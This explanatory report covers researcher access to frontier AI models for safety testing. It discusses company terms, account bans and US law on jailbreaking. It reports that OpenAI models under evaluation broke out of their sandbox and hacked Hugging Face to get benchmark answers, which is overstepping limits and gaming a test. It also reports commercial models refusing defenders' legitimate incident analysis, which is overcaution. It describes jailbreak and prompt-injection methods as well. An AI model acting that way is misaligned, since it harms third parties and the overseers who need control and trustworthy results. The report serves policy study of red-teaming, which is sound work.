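# Who May Test Frontier AI Models for Safety Failures: Researcher Access, Safe Harbours and Vetting

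## What is probing a frontier model, and who does it?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra or Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. Probing one means trying to make it fail, for instance by coaxing it into explaining how to make a nerve agent or tricking it into giving away a user's private files. This is usually called red teaming, after the military exercises in which a "red team" plays the enemy. Both AI companies and people outside them do a lot of it, with the outsiders working under conditions that the companies and, increasingly, governments set.

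The case for outside testing is that AI companies should not "grade their own homework", as *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), puts it. The brief says developers cited their internal red teaming as evidence of safety but did not release evaluations that others could reproduce.

### How outsiders reach a model

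The easiest way to probe a model is through its chat product. A tester types prompts and reads the replies like any other customer, so the test covers the model, the company's standing instructions, the filters around it and any tools it can use. This helps show what an ordinary user might run into, but one person can't type enough prompts to measure anything well.

A programming interface, or API, lets the tester's own software send prompts, by the thousand if money and rate limits allow, and record every reply. Researchers can then compare how often a model gives way to different phrasings. But they cannot control which version of the model replies. The problems for evaluators listed in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) include companies updating a model in the middle of a test and quietly substituting a weaker version when their servers are overloaded.

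Both routes give black-box access, meaning that the tester sees only what goes into the model and what comes out. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes how a company can give evaluators more than this without exposing the model's internals. The company can provide a version that was not trained to refuse harmful requests, switch off the filters, or show the reasoning the model writes out before it answers. Any of these helps an evaluator distinguish a model that cannot do something dangerous from one that merely refuses to. Someone testing the public product usually can't tell the difference.

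Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals. The tester may see log-probabilities, which record how likely the model was to produce each word, or may fine-tune the model (train it further on data of the tester's choosing). If a model gives a particular dangerous reply once in ten thousand tries, a black-box tester would need about 30,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it, while a tester with log-probabilities can calculate the odds of that reply directly. White-box access gives a full view of the internals, including the model's activity as it runs, and the means to alter them. Charnock and colleagues argue that it can expose dangerous capabilities that prompting misses. It also gives a tester the most to leak or steal, but Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage much of that risk by keeping the model on their own servers and letting testers work through a controlled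 interface.

Another kind of access, which *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) calls "outside-the-box", gives auditors the context they need to make sense of a result. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists source code, training data and the company's internal test results as examples. Developers decide who gets this context or access to a model's internals, and few outsiders get either. Testing time is also short. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. By contrast, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

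Almost none of this applies to models whose weights can be downloaded. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers that make up a trained model, and some developers publish them. Anyone with enough computing power can run such an open-weight model, examine its internals and remove its refusals, without needing an account that someone could close. Most academic work on evaluating AI developed around open-weight models. Findings about an open-weight model may also hold for a closed one, but someone still has to check.

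### What testers look for

The best-known failure is harmful help, where a model assists with something its developer meant it to refuse. A jailbreak is a prompt or technique that gets past the model's safeguards (trained refusals, filters and account monitoring). Bias is less obvious and takes more comparisons to detect. For example, a tester might submit the same job application under different names and compare the model's assessments. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists "harmful or discriminatory outputs" among the things red teams look for.

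Models can also leak private information, including text they were trained on. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues worked on extracting training data from commercial language models, and NIST cites their work as an example of reporting a flaw in coordination with the companies concerned.

Deception is harder to measure, because a model that recognises a test may behave well for that reason alone. Apollo raised this worry about Claude Sonnet 4.5, which deceived its testers at low rates. The rates might have been low because the model was honest, or only because it recognised that it was being tested.

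Agents are models that browse, run programs and act on a user's behalf, so their safety failures can include actions as well as text. When OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety flaws in its products, it listed first the attacks that use third-party text, such as text on a web page, to take control of a user's agent and make it leak data or do harm. An attack qualifies only if it works at least half the time.

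### Testing a model and using one to test something else

People use "security research" to mean both testing an AI model and using one to test other systems, which causes a good deal of confusion about what the AI companies' vetting schemes allow. A researcher might test ChatGPT's agent by planting hidden instructions on a web page to see whether it will obey them and hand over data from a dummy account. A penetration tester hired to break into a bank's systems might ask a model to look for weaknesses in the bank's code, using the model as a tool, like a scanner or a debugger.

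Most of the prominent schemes cover using a model to test the security of other systems, not testing the model itself. According to its help page for Daybreak, a suite of cybersecurity products, OpenAI offers approved users fewer refusals for defensive work on systems they own or have explicit authority to test, but its usage policies still apply. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* likewise loosens only the safeguards on hacking and leaves those for biology and other fields unchanged. A penetration tester approved by Anthropic would have no more permission than any other customer to attack the model's biology safeguards.

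One reason is that the schemes have a different purpose. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* describes the extra identity checks as a way to put riskier capabilities in the hands of more defenders, which is a different goal from finding faults in OpenAI's models. Another reason is probably that only the AI company can authorise a test of its model. A bank can sign a document that authorises a test of the bank, and a vetting team can ask to see it. When the model is the target, the AI company gives permission through bounties and contracts instead. Anthropic, for example, takes reports of cyber jailbreaks in its Claude Fable 5 model through HackerOne, a platform that runs bounty programmes.

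Testing a model and using its capabilities overlap in one case. To find out how dangerous a model is as a hacker, testers have to let it hack something, normally a mock network built for the purpose. OpenAI, for example, gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to the UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to evaluate both its hacking capabilities and its safeguards.

### Who tests, and with whose permission

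Company staff do the earliest testing and have the deepest access. Companies also hire or invite red teamers for particular jobs. Anthropic describes using both internal and external red teams on problems that include deception and jailbreaking. Its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) describes a bounty on its safeguards that was open only to invited participants. Independent evaluators such as Apollo and METR also assess models, usually under an agreement with the developer. Government institutes do similar work for the state.

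Academics, journalists and hobbyists mostly make do with the public product, the API or open weights. *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023), an interview study of people who break language models and share how they did it, found that many did it out of curiosity or for fun, and some hoped to make the technology safer. None said they wanted to do harm, but people would be expected to tell an interviewer that, as the study acknowledges, and it had deliberately sought out those who work in the open.

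Permission to test can come from four places:

- **The company's general terms.** OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) allow every customer to evaluate and benchmark models, within limits, but forbid "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards".
- **A special agreement.** The company lifts a restriction for a particular partner and purpose, often in writing.
- **The state.** A law or an official names a person or body that may run tests which would otherwise be an offence.
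- **Nobody.** The tester goes ahead against the terms, or works on downloaded weights where no company controls access.

### Telling a researcher from an attacker

Companies limit who may probe their models largely because the same prompt can come from someone who wants to fix a weakness or someone who wants to exploit it, a problem none of them has solved. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which is a sensible request from the programmer who wrote the code but an alarming one from a thief who has copied it.

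In the second draft of its guidelines on misuse (AI 800-1, January 2025), NIST concedes that when someone uses a model to write software, draft emails or probe a computer system, research and attack "may not be easily distinguished" without more context. This undermines each of the usual defences. A model trained to refuse can judge only by the request, and an attacker can disguise a phishing email as ordinary business outreach or split a malicious program into harmless-looking parts. Filters have the same problem. Monitoring an account over weeks gives the company more evidence, but NIST expects real security research to still resemble misuse.

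Those passages are about hacking. People who test the model itself are arguably worse off, because they ask for exactly what the safeguards exist to block. Another part of NIST's draft sorts biological and chemical tasks by how much legitimate use they have. It finds that red teaming is the only legitimate reason to ask for help getting round the checks meant to keep dangerous biological material from the wrong buyers. A tester's prompt may be identical to an attacker's.

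In its account of Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic says the difference lies outside the text, in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". Because it cannot reliably determine this, it chose to block some requests that it believes are harmless, with a wider margin of caution for Fable 5 than for earlier models. This can block legitimate users, including victims of a break-in. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent undergoing evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the intrusion with commercial frontier models, but the providers' safeguards stopped them. They finished the job with an open-weight model on their own machines, according to *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, an August 2026 analysis by disclose.io, which campaigns for clear rules on reporting flaws.

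*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) warns of another problem with blocking everyone who looks suspicious: the threat of suspension discourages honest researchers, while malicious users go on exploiting the same weaknesses. It proposes that companies review researchers in advance, or at least after an unfair suspension. It judges that companies could tell the two groups apart, but admits that doing so without notable cost to them is difficult.

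Software companies have already faced the problem of telling researchers from attackers, whose activity looks much alike in a server's logs. They responded by writing down how an honest tester should behave and judging people by that. A vulnerability disclosure policy tells finders where to report a flaw and what the company will do about it, and a bug bounty pays them for the report. Stanford HAI notes that software researchers also have voluntary promises from companies and safeguards from the US Justice Department, and that AI safety testers had nothing comparable. NIST's draft guidance urges AI developers to adopt the same tools, along with a safe harbour, which is a promise not to punish testers who act in good faith. The guidance is voluntary, and NIST had not issued a final version by late August 2026.

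The answer borrowed from software security does not fit AI models perfectly. Software researchers can often attack a program on their own machines, but a closed model runs only on servers its developer controls, so testers need an account to reach it. A software company can also usually patch a bug once it hears of it, whereas Anthropic acknowledges that some jailbreaks exploit something so basic to the model that a fix will take a long time. Publishing such a jailbreak could leave a working attack in circulation until it is fixed.

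## What do company terms forbid, and how are they enforced?

Anyone who opens an account to use a closed model accepts the developer's terms of service. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid most of what a red teamer does unless the company has approved it beforehand.

Each company has a usage policy, which lists forbidden uses for all customers, and separate contracts for consumers and businesses. OpenAI's current usage policies took effect on 20 November 2026. Its *Terms of Use* (2026), the contract for consumers outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, dates from 1 January. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a ConductAtlas page that tracks changes to it. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) took effect on 8 October 2025. In the table, the wording on safeguards and training comes from the usage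 policies, and the rest comes from the consumer contracts.

| Activity | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Getting past safeguards | Bans "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards" | Bans bypassing guardrails, "e.g., jailbreaking or prompt injection", without its prior authorisation |
| Training other models on the replies | Bans this for models meant as "alternatives to or substitutes for" its own | Bans this without its prior authorisation |
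| Reverse engineering | Bans attempts to "discover the source code or underlying components" | Bans attempts to "decompile, reverse engineer, disassemble" |
| Collecting replies with a script | Bans users from acting to "programmatically extract data or Output" | Bans access "through automated or non-human means", except through the API or with permission |

OpenAI does not define "unsolicited safety testing", but the phrase seems to cover red-teaming a model without an invitation. It appears in the same list as terrorism and weapons development. A researcher who measures how often jailbreaks succeed is arguably doing both unsolicited testing and the benchmarking that OpenAI allows, and OpenAI does not explain which rule applies.

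Researchers can use scripts to collect data through the API, but they still may not bypass safeguards. A June 2025 copy of OpenAI's business agreement let customers extract data in the ways the service permits, but repeated the ban on bypassing "safety mitigations".

Both companies also forbid users to seek help with certain content and activities, such as chemical weapons, fraud and child sexual abuse material. Anthropic's list has no exception for people who ask only as a test. Anthropic does exempt security research on systems that the researcher owns or has permission to test, but attacking Claude itself requires Anthropic's permission. Anthropic asks people who come across a harmful or biased reply by accident to report it.

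Some clauses could affect what researchers study or publish. Anthropic's consumer terms forbid conduct that the company reasonably believes exposes it to "detriment of any type, including reputational harms". Read literally, this could cover a study that makes Claude look bad. OpenAI's restrictions on training extend to outputs from an evaluation if someone later uses or supplies them to train a rival model. A researcher who publishes a large set of ChatGPT's failures might therefore have to worry about who downloads it. OpenAI also forbids attempts to extract "protected reasoning" by getting round its safeguards. This presumably means the hidden reasoning that its models write before answering, which researchers studying deception would want to read.

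Neither company offers a general exception for safety research. OpenAI may exempt "specific partners" case by case, after considering who they are, what they plan to do and what precautions they will take. The one example it gives is national security, intelligence and law enforcement. Anthropic bans jailbreaking without prior authorisation, but its policy does not set out how to apply for it.

### From automatic flag to appeal

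Enforcement often starts with software. OpenAI uses automated detection, according to its *Our commitment to community safety*, and Anthropic runs filters that can block a reply as the model produces it. Anthropic's policy says that a block "does not by itself indicate a violation", but the message on the screen has not always matched this. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to look for interesting patterns in some new settings of Git, a program that tracks changes to code. The tool returned an error saying the request "appears to violate our Usage Policy", with a link to apply for the Cyber Verification Program.

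Helton knew about the block, but Anthropic's Fable 5 at first downgraded some requests about AI development without telling the user. After a backlash in June 2026, Anthropic promised to disclose such downgrades (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). A silent downgrade is worse for a tester than an open refusal, because the tester may record a weakened answer as the best the model can do.

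Under its consumer terms, Anthropic may train models on conversations flagged for safety review, even if the user has opted out of training. Someone who finds a jailbreak in the chat product may therefore be revealing the method to Anthropic and helping to fix it without filing a report.

The next step is usually a warning. OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?* lists attempts to get round safety filters and "excessive or abnormal usage patterns" among the common causes. OpenAI says that a warning is not a suspension, but that further violations may lead to one. It also advises users to avoid prompts that might produce forbidden content, which a red teamer can't do without giving up the test. Anthropic warns users whose prompts it believes break its policy. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* says that warnings to API customers depend on the level of violations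 across the whole account, so one student's experiments could lead to a warning for a laboratory that shares an account.

Anthropic can slow, limit, suspend or close an account if it suspects a violation. OpenAI can suspend or close one if it determines that the user broke its rules or that the use "could cause risk or harm". Neither promises to warn the user first. OpenAI's consumer terms guarantee advance notice before it closes an account for inactivity, but not for a violation. Anthropic reserves the right to end a consumer's access without notice.

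Users banned from Anthropic's individual plans can still log in to export their conversations, although Anthropic may restrict what they can retrieve, depending on the violation. Anthropic can also put an entire organisation on hold for "unusual activity", and members in good standing can then ask for a review.

To appeal, a banned Anthropic user logs in and fills out a form. OpenAI asks users to follow the link in its email, or to use an online form if they can't get to the email, and to explain the context of their use. Neither company's help page gives a deadline for an answer or mentions safety research as grounds for an appeal. Anthropic warns on its page that replies are taking longer than normal. *False Positive Account Deactivation*, an anonymous and unconfirmed post on OpenAI's user forum, complains of a deactivation notice with no appeal link, only a suggestion to contact the help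 centre.

According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. That is roughly one appeal for every 29 bans, and about 11% of appeals succeeded. Many of the banned accounts probably belonged to spammers or to people in countries that Anthropic does not serve, who would have little reason to appeal. Bans had also risen nearly eightfold from the 1.45 million reported for the previous six months. OpenAI's help page on warnings and appeals has no comparable figures.

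### Known bans and warnings

Few penalties against people testing a model are on the public record. In the best-known case, the artist Reid Southen showed that the image generator Midjourney would reproduce scenes from films. Midjourney banned Southen, and did so again when the artist returned with a new account. Anthropic's current policy forbids users to get round a ban by opening another account, so a researcher who does this to finish a study commits a further violation.

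In September 2024, OpenAI sent warnings to users who asked its new o1 model about its hidden reasoning. OpenAI wanted to protect the reasoning itself, so users could be warned even if they were not seeking anything dangerous. The company's current ban on extracting protected reasoning covers much the same behaviour.

A user also reported being banned in October 2026 for reverse engineering a television. The only evidence is the user's own account, and the case seems to involve using a model to study another product rather than testing the model itself.

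### The Hugging Face intrusion

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows that safeguards can hinder legitimate work even when no one loses an account. It began while OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. To measure the models' maximum capability, the company had reduced their refusals and left off the filters it uses in its products.

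The models had no direct internet access, but they could install software packages through an intermediary server. OpenAI (2026) later disclosed that they found a previously unknown flaw in that server's software and eventually reached a machine with internet access. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the benchmark and broke in to get them. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that a malicious dataset ran code on one of its machines, which let the intruder collect credentials and spread through several internal systems over a weekend.

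*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the attack lasted from 9 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July but did not yet know whose model was responsible. OpenAI announced on 21 July that the models were its own.

Hugging Face's responders wanted to use AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, reconstruct what had happened and separate real damage from decoys. That meant submitting large amounts of genuine attack commands and malicious code. Forlini reports that Anthropic's commercial models Opus and Fable "refused a large part of that work".

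They instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and finished in hours what would normally take days. Keeping the work in-house also meant they did not have to send the attacker's data, or the credentials in it, to an outside company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack. It adds that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

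Hugging Face was better placed than most victims because it had servers that could run a large model. A small company without such servers might have had to read the log by hand.

OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program now covers incident response and malware analysis in its lowest tier, and Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days. The July attack lasted about twice that long, so the programme will mostly help people who applied before they needed access.

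### Why the rules are broad

The companies point to real misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including hacking, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. OpenAI revokes a user's access when it detects that they may be using its tools to plan violence. In a case like that, waiting to hear the user's side could do far more harm than wrongly suspending someone for a week.

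Mistakes also do more harm as models become more capable. Anthropic cited rapid advances over the previous year when it revised its rules on hacking and agents in August 2025 (*Usage policy update*, 2025). OpenAI justifies its restrictions on training by arguing that a model trained on another model's outputs can pick up that model's capabilities without its safeguards. Safety testers usually aren't training a rival model, but a study that sends thousands of scripted prompts could be hard for a monitoring system to distinguish from an attempt to copy the model.

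California, Connecticut, Illinois and New York have passed laws that require large developers to plan for catastrophic risks, including cyberattacks. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* argues that these laws give companies one more reason to refuse ambiguous requests. It calls the effect on research an inference, since none of the laws orders companies to block prompts and companies' filters predate them.

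A broad ban is also easier to enforce, because a company that forbids all unapproved jailbreaking can act without first working out whether the user means well. This is a good reason to be able to suspend accounts quickly, but a weaker reason to keep an account closed once its owner has explained the work and reported the flaw. Neither company's published rules promise to reopen an account in that case.

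Nobody outside the companies knows how many safety researchers they have warned or banned. Anthropic's totals do not separate researchers from spammers or people in unsupported countries. The companies may not know either, since most people don't state their profession when they open an account. Researchers who never start are even harder to count. The 2024 safe-harbour proposal warned that the threat of suspension discourages honest testers, but someone who drops a study for fear of losing an account will not appear in any company's figures on bans or appeals.

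## Can a good-faith tester be prosecuted or sued?

Companies usually respond to unapproved testing by closing the tester's account, but US law allows heavier penalties. A federal prosecutor could in theory charge a tester under the federal computer crime statute. An AI company could sue under the same statute, under copyright law's ban on breaking digital locks, for breach of contract or for misappropriating trade secrets. Most of these claims look weak against someone who has only typed prompts into an ordinary account, but courts have had few chances to apply them to AI models.

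### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main federal law against hacking, makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer by accessing it "without authorization" or by exceeding one's authorized access. The Act covers nearly every computer connected to the internet, including the servers that run ChatGPT and Claude. The basic offence carries up to a year in prison, or up to five if, for example, the person did it for financial gain. Victims can also sue, usually if the incident cost them at least $5,000 within a year, including the cost of investigating it.

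Congress never defined "authorization". For years, prosecutors and some companies argued that anyone who used a computer in a forbidden way exceeded their authorised access. If that were right, almost any jailbreak could be a federal crime, because the terms of service forbid jailbreaking.

The Supreme Court rejected most of this argument in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a Georgia police sergeant, took money to look up a licence plate in a police database. He had a valid login but was supposed to use it only for police work. The Court held, by six votes to three, that Van Buren had not broken the Act. People exceed their authorised access only if they get into parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files, folders or databases. Their reason for looking makes no difference. The Court called this a "gates-up-or-down" test.

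Someone with a paid chatbot account is authorised to use the chat window. A model's refusal doesn't look much like an access barrier, because a tester who gets past it has made the model write something its developer didn't want, but has not opened a locked file. The tester's legal position is weaker if the trick exposes stored information that the company meant to hide, such as the system prompt (the standing instructions that a company gives its model). Using an AI agent to read another customer's files would look much like ordinary hacking.

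In a footnote to *Van Buren*, the Court declined to decide whether only technical barriers can make access unauthorised or whether a contract or policy can too. An AI company could therefore argue that its ban on jailbreaking makes a tester's access unauthorised. That argument would be hard to reconcile with the rest of the opinion, in which the majority worried about criminalising people who break everyday computer rules.

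Testers take a bigger risk if they continue after a ban. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that breaking a website's terms does not by itself violate the Act, but continuing to access the site after its owner has expressly withdrawn permission can. Power Ventures had kept going after Facebook sent it a cease-and-desist letter. A researcher who opens a second account after a ban is in a similar position, although an automated suspension notice is arguably less explicit than a lawyer's letter.

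The Act also punishes people who deliberately damage a computer, even one they have permission to use. This matters most for tests of agents, because a researcher who hides instructions on a public web page could cause a stranger's agent to delete files. That is a good reason to run such tests on dummy accounts and private pages.

### The Justice Department's charging policy

In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Act. The change followed years of discussion between the department and security researchers, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a weekly bulletin from disclose.io. To qualify, people must access a computer solely to test, investigate or fix a security flaw, work in a way designed to avoid harm, and use what they learn mainly to make such systems safer. Finding a flaw to extort money from the owner does not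 qualify. The department also said that breaking the terms of a service open to the public is not enough on its own to justify charges.

The policy is guidance for the department's own lawyers, and it states that it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. A defendant could not get a case dismissed just by showing that the department broke the policy, and the department can withdraw it without asking Congress. The policy does not bind state prosecutors, who have their own computer crime laws, or prevent a company from suing.

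The word "security" is another problem for model testers. Geiger and Chopra of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy point out that people test AI for discrimination, toxic language, inaccuracy and sexual images of real people, none of which is necessarily a security or safety matter. Someone who shows that hidden text can make an agent leak passwords has clearly found a security flaw, but the policy might not cover a study showing that a model marks down job applicants with foreign names, because that is probably not a security flaw. After the 2024 copyright rulemaking, Geiger and Chopra reported that the department was exploring protections for people who disclose AI flaws.

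### When an AI agent does the testing

Many testers now use software to send prompts, which raises the question of who is accessing the company's computer. The Ninth Circuit addressed a version of this question on 4 August 2026, in a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an agent that can visit Amazon for a user, and Amazon had won a preliminary injunction against it in March.

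The appeals court lifted the injunction. *Policy Pulse* reports that the judges called the agent "a tool, not a person" and thought Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity had "accessed" its servers, because a user who directs an agent is the one accessing the site.

By the same reasoning, a researcher who runs an automated jailbreaking program against a model is responsible for what the program does, and the company that wrote the program is probably not accessing the model. But the ruling does not decide when the user's own access is authorised. The judges also limited the ruling to the federal Act and its California equivalent, and left Amazon free to pursue contract and tort claims.

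### Section 1201 and the ban on breaking digital locks

The second federal statute is the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which Congress passed in 1998, partly to stop mass copying of films and music. Section 1201 forbids anyone to "circumvent a technological measure that effectively controls access to" a copyrighted work, for example by decrypting a protected DVD. A company can sue over a violation, but prosecutors must show that the person acted wilfully and for commercial or private financial gain.

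The section could apply to model testing because copyright probably protects at least part of the programs that make up a chatbot. If a filter or refusal counts as a lock on those programs, a jailbreak might count as breaking the lock.

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular uses from the ban, acting on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. Petitioners must prove that the ban will more likely than not hinder lawful uses of a class of works over the next three years (Federal Register, 2024). An exemption lapses unless the Librarian renews it.

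One existing exemption covers good-faith security research, but only on a lawfully acquired device or with permission from the computer's owner or operator. It can protect someone who buys a router and takes it apart. But a closed model runs on its developer's servers, so an uninvited tester has neither the device nor the permission.

### The 2024 petition for AI research

In the ninth round of exemptions, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for permission to break access controls on generative AI models to study their biases. HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council and a group of academics supported the idea and widened it to "trustworthiness" research, which would include studying other harmful or undesirable replies. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to stress the value of such research. Opponents included the organizations responsible for copy protection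 on DVDs and Blu-ray discs, which feared the exemption would cover any disc player with AI in it.

In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), Shira Perlmutter, then the Register of Copyrights, recommended refusing an exemption for this research. She accepted that the research was valuable and probably did not infringe copyright, but concluded that section 1201 was not the obstacle. Companies control their own servers and can close an account whatever copyright law allows, so an exemption would not reopen it.

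Perlmutter also doubted that the researchers were circumventing anything in the legal sense. The Office went through the techniques they had described:

| Barrier | How researchers get past it | Why this is probably not circumvention |
|---|---|---|
| Account requirement | Open a new account after a ban, or break the terms with an existing one | They log in with valid credentials and leave the login system intact |
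| Rate limit | Wait longer between requests, or switch internet addresses | Waiting complies with the limit, and the limit is not a lock that needs a key |
| Filters and refusals | Write a jailbreak prompt | The system appears to process the prompt like any other, and countless ordinary prompts get through |
| Refusal training | Fine-tune the model | The training is unlikely to count as a lock, and even harmless fine-tuning can weaken it by accident |

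Hacking the login system itself would be a different matter. The U.S. Copyright Office compared a jailbreak prompt to clever wording, which may defeat a safeguard's purpose but does not switch the safeguard off. The closest example to traditional lock-breaking was a string of seemingly random characters that researchers had added to a prompt to get past a model's refusals. The Office thought even this might affect the safeguard no more than a well-written prompt does.

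The Office was also unsure which copyrighted work a chatbot user accesses. Users may interact directly only with a program that passes messages to and from the model, and it was not settled whether copyright protects models at all.

Supporters argued that fear of section 1201 discouraged research even if no one sued. Perlmutter asked for examples and found none tied to the statute. One team had cut back its tests of Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, because repeated jailbreak attempts got its accounts suspended, but it did not mention the law as a reason. When Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen, it also added a warning to its terms that users who try to violate intellectual property rights may face legal action. Southen opened two more accounts anyway and finished the project, and the Office saw no evidence of a section 1201 claim or threat against the artist.

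This made fear hard to prove, because abandoned studies rarely leave a record. But an exemption could have done harm by implying that everyone outside its terms was breaking the law, which was one of Perlmutter's reasons for refusing it.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the part of the Commerce Department that advises on these exemptions, disagreed with Perlmutter and supported an exemption. It gave weight to academics' reports that the statute had deterred them. It agreed that creating new accounts and getting around rate limits fall outside section 1201. Unlike Perlmutter, though, it would class a jailbreak as circumvention if a researcher tricks a model into revealing a system prompt that its developer trained it to keep secret.

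The agency also suggested reading the existing security exemption to cover some research on biased or infringing AI replies. Perlmutter declined, partly because the exemption's conditions would still exclude people testing a company's servers without permission. She had "significant reservations" about dropping those conditions, since testers would be using computing power that somebody else pays for.

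Geiger and Chopra, whose allies at the Hacking Policy Council had asked for the clarification, call the reasoning behind the refusal good news. A researcher threatened under section 1201 for jailbreaking can now quote the Copyright Office in reply. But the Center for Cybersecurity Policy stresses that the reasoning is not an exemption. A court could disagree with the Office, and breaking encryption for research unrelated to security is probably still illegal. The Office added that its finding was "not an approval of this conduct".

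### The 2027 round

The next set of exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030, and petitions for it closed on 24 August 2026. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the Register backed renewing every existing exemption in a notice on 28 October, except the one for repairing medical devices, which must go through the full process again. The security research exemption should therefore be renewed. The Librarian has never granted an exemption for testing AI, so the Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* lists none.

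Any protection for AI testers would have to come from the petitions for new or expanded exemptions, which the Copyright Office has sorted into ten classes. *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026) describes six of them, which cover captioning, disc playback, smart televisions, video games (two classes) and repairs. None of the six concerns AI research. Neither Gayed nor the Office's summary page identifies the other four, so it is unclear whether any of them does.

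Gayed quotes the Office as confirming in the October notice that an existing exemption for text and data mining lets academics at nonprofit institutions break digital locks to compile training data. That helps people who build models for research, but not people who test someone else's models.

Supporters of the ten classes must file their evidence by 7 December 2026. Opponents then have until 22 February 2027, and replies are due on 22 March. If none of the classes covers AI testing, researchers will have to wait until the next round to ask again. They would benefit from collecting evidence in the meantime, ideally from someone who dropped a study on a lawyer's advice about section 1201.

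### Breach of contract

Breach of contract is the easiest claim to prove, because the tester accepted terms that forbid jailbreaking and then jailbroke the model. It is not a crime, but good faith is generally no defence to it.

The company would have more trouble showing what the breach cost. Contract damages normally compensate for a loss, and a few hundred prompts from a paying subscriber cost very little. Bad publicity could cost much more, but a company would struggle to recover that loss if it came from a study that accurately described its product. It might do better to ask a judge to stop the testing or order the tester to delete the results.

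The protections against the two federal statutes do not cover claims for breaking a company's terms of service. The Justice Department's policy concerns criminal charges, and a copyright exemption lifts only the ban on circumvention. At the 2024 hearings, a lawyer for the film, music and video game industries argued that the Copyright Office "can't immunize researchers" from liability for breaking terms of service. A company can protect researchers from its own claims by promising not to sue.

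### Trade secrets

A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Under federal law, the owner can sue someone who obtains it by improper means, such as theft or breaking a duty of secrecy. Reverse engineering is not improper in itself, although a contract may forbid it.

Most of what red teamers collect would be hard to call a trade secret. If any subscriber can get a chatbot to write a racist joke, the joke isn't confidential. A system prompt or a model's hidden reasoning is more likely to qualify, but it is unsettled whether extracting either one with deceptive prompts counts as improper means.

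A case about iPhones shows how quickly such a claim can get research removed from the internet. On 18 June 2026, the security firm Paradigm Shift Technology published a method of exploiting a flaw in the permanent start-up code of some Apple chips, which Apple cannot patch. Magnet Forensics sued on 7 July, alleging that the method came from its own confidential work, which Mario Del Gaudio had seen as a contractor for the company. Paradigm Shift maintains that its research was independent.

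At a hearing on 16 July, Judge Victoria Marie Calvert of the federal court in northern Georgia found that Magnet was likely to succeed on its trade-secret and contract claims. The judge ordered Paradigm Shift and Del Gaudio to take down the article, the code and the technical write-up by the end of 23 July. That was 16 days after Magnet sued, and there had been no trial. *Policy Pulse* (2026), which reported the order in its July issue, notes that existing safe harbours for security researchers address anti-hacking laws but not trade-secret or contract claims.

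Magnet's case depends on a contractor who allegedly had inside knowledge. An ordinary subscriber has none, so the order does not mean that an AI company could get a similar one against any critic. Former employees, invited red teamers and independent evaluators have the most reason to worry, because they may have signed confidentiality agreements and seen things the public has not. A company could argue that their later findings draw on what they learned inside, even if they reached those findings independently.

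### Suits and threats so far

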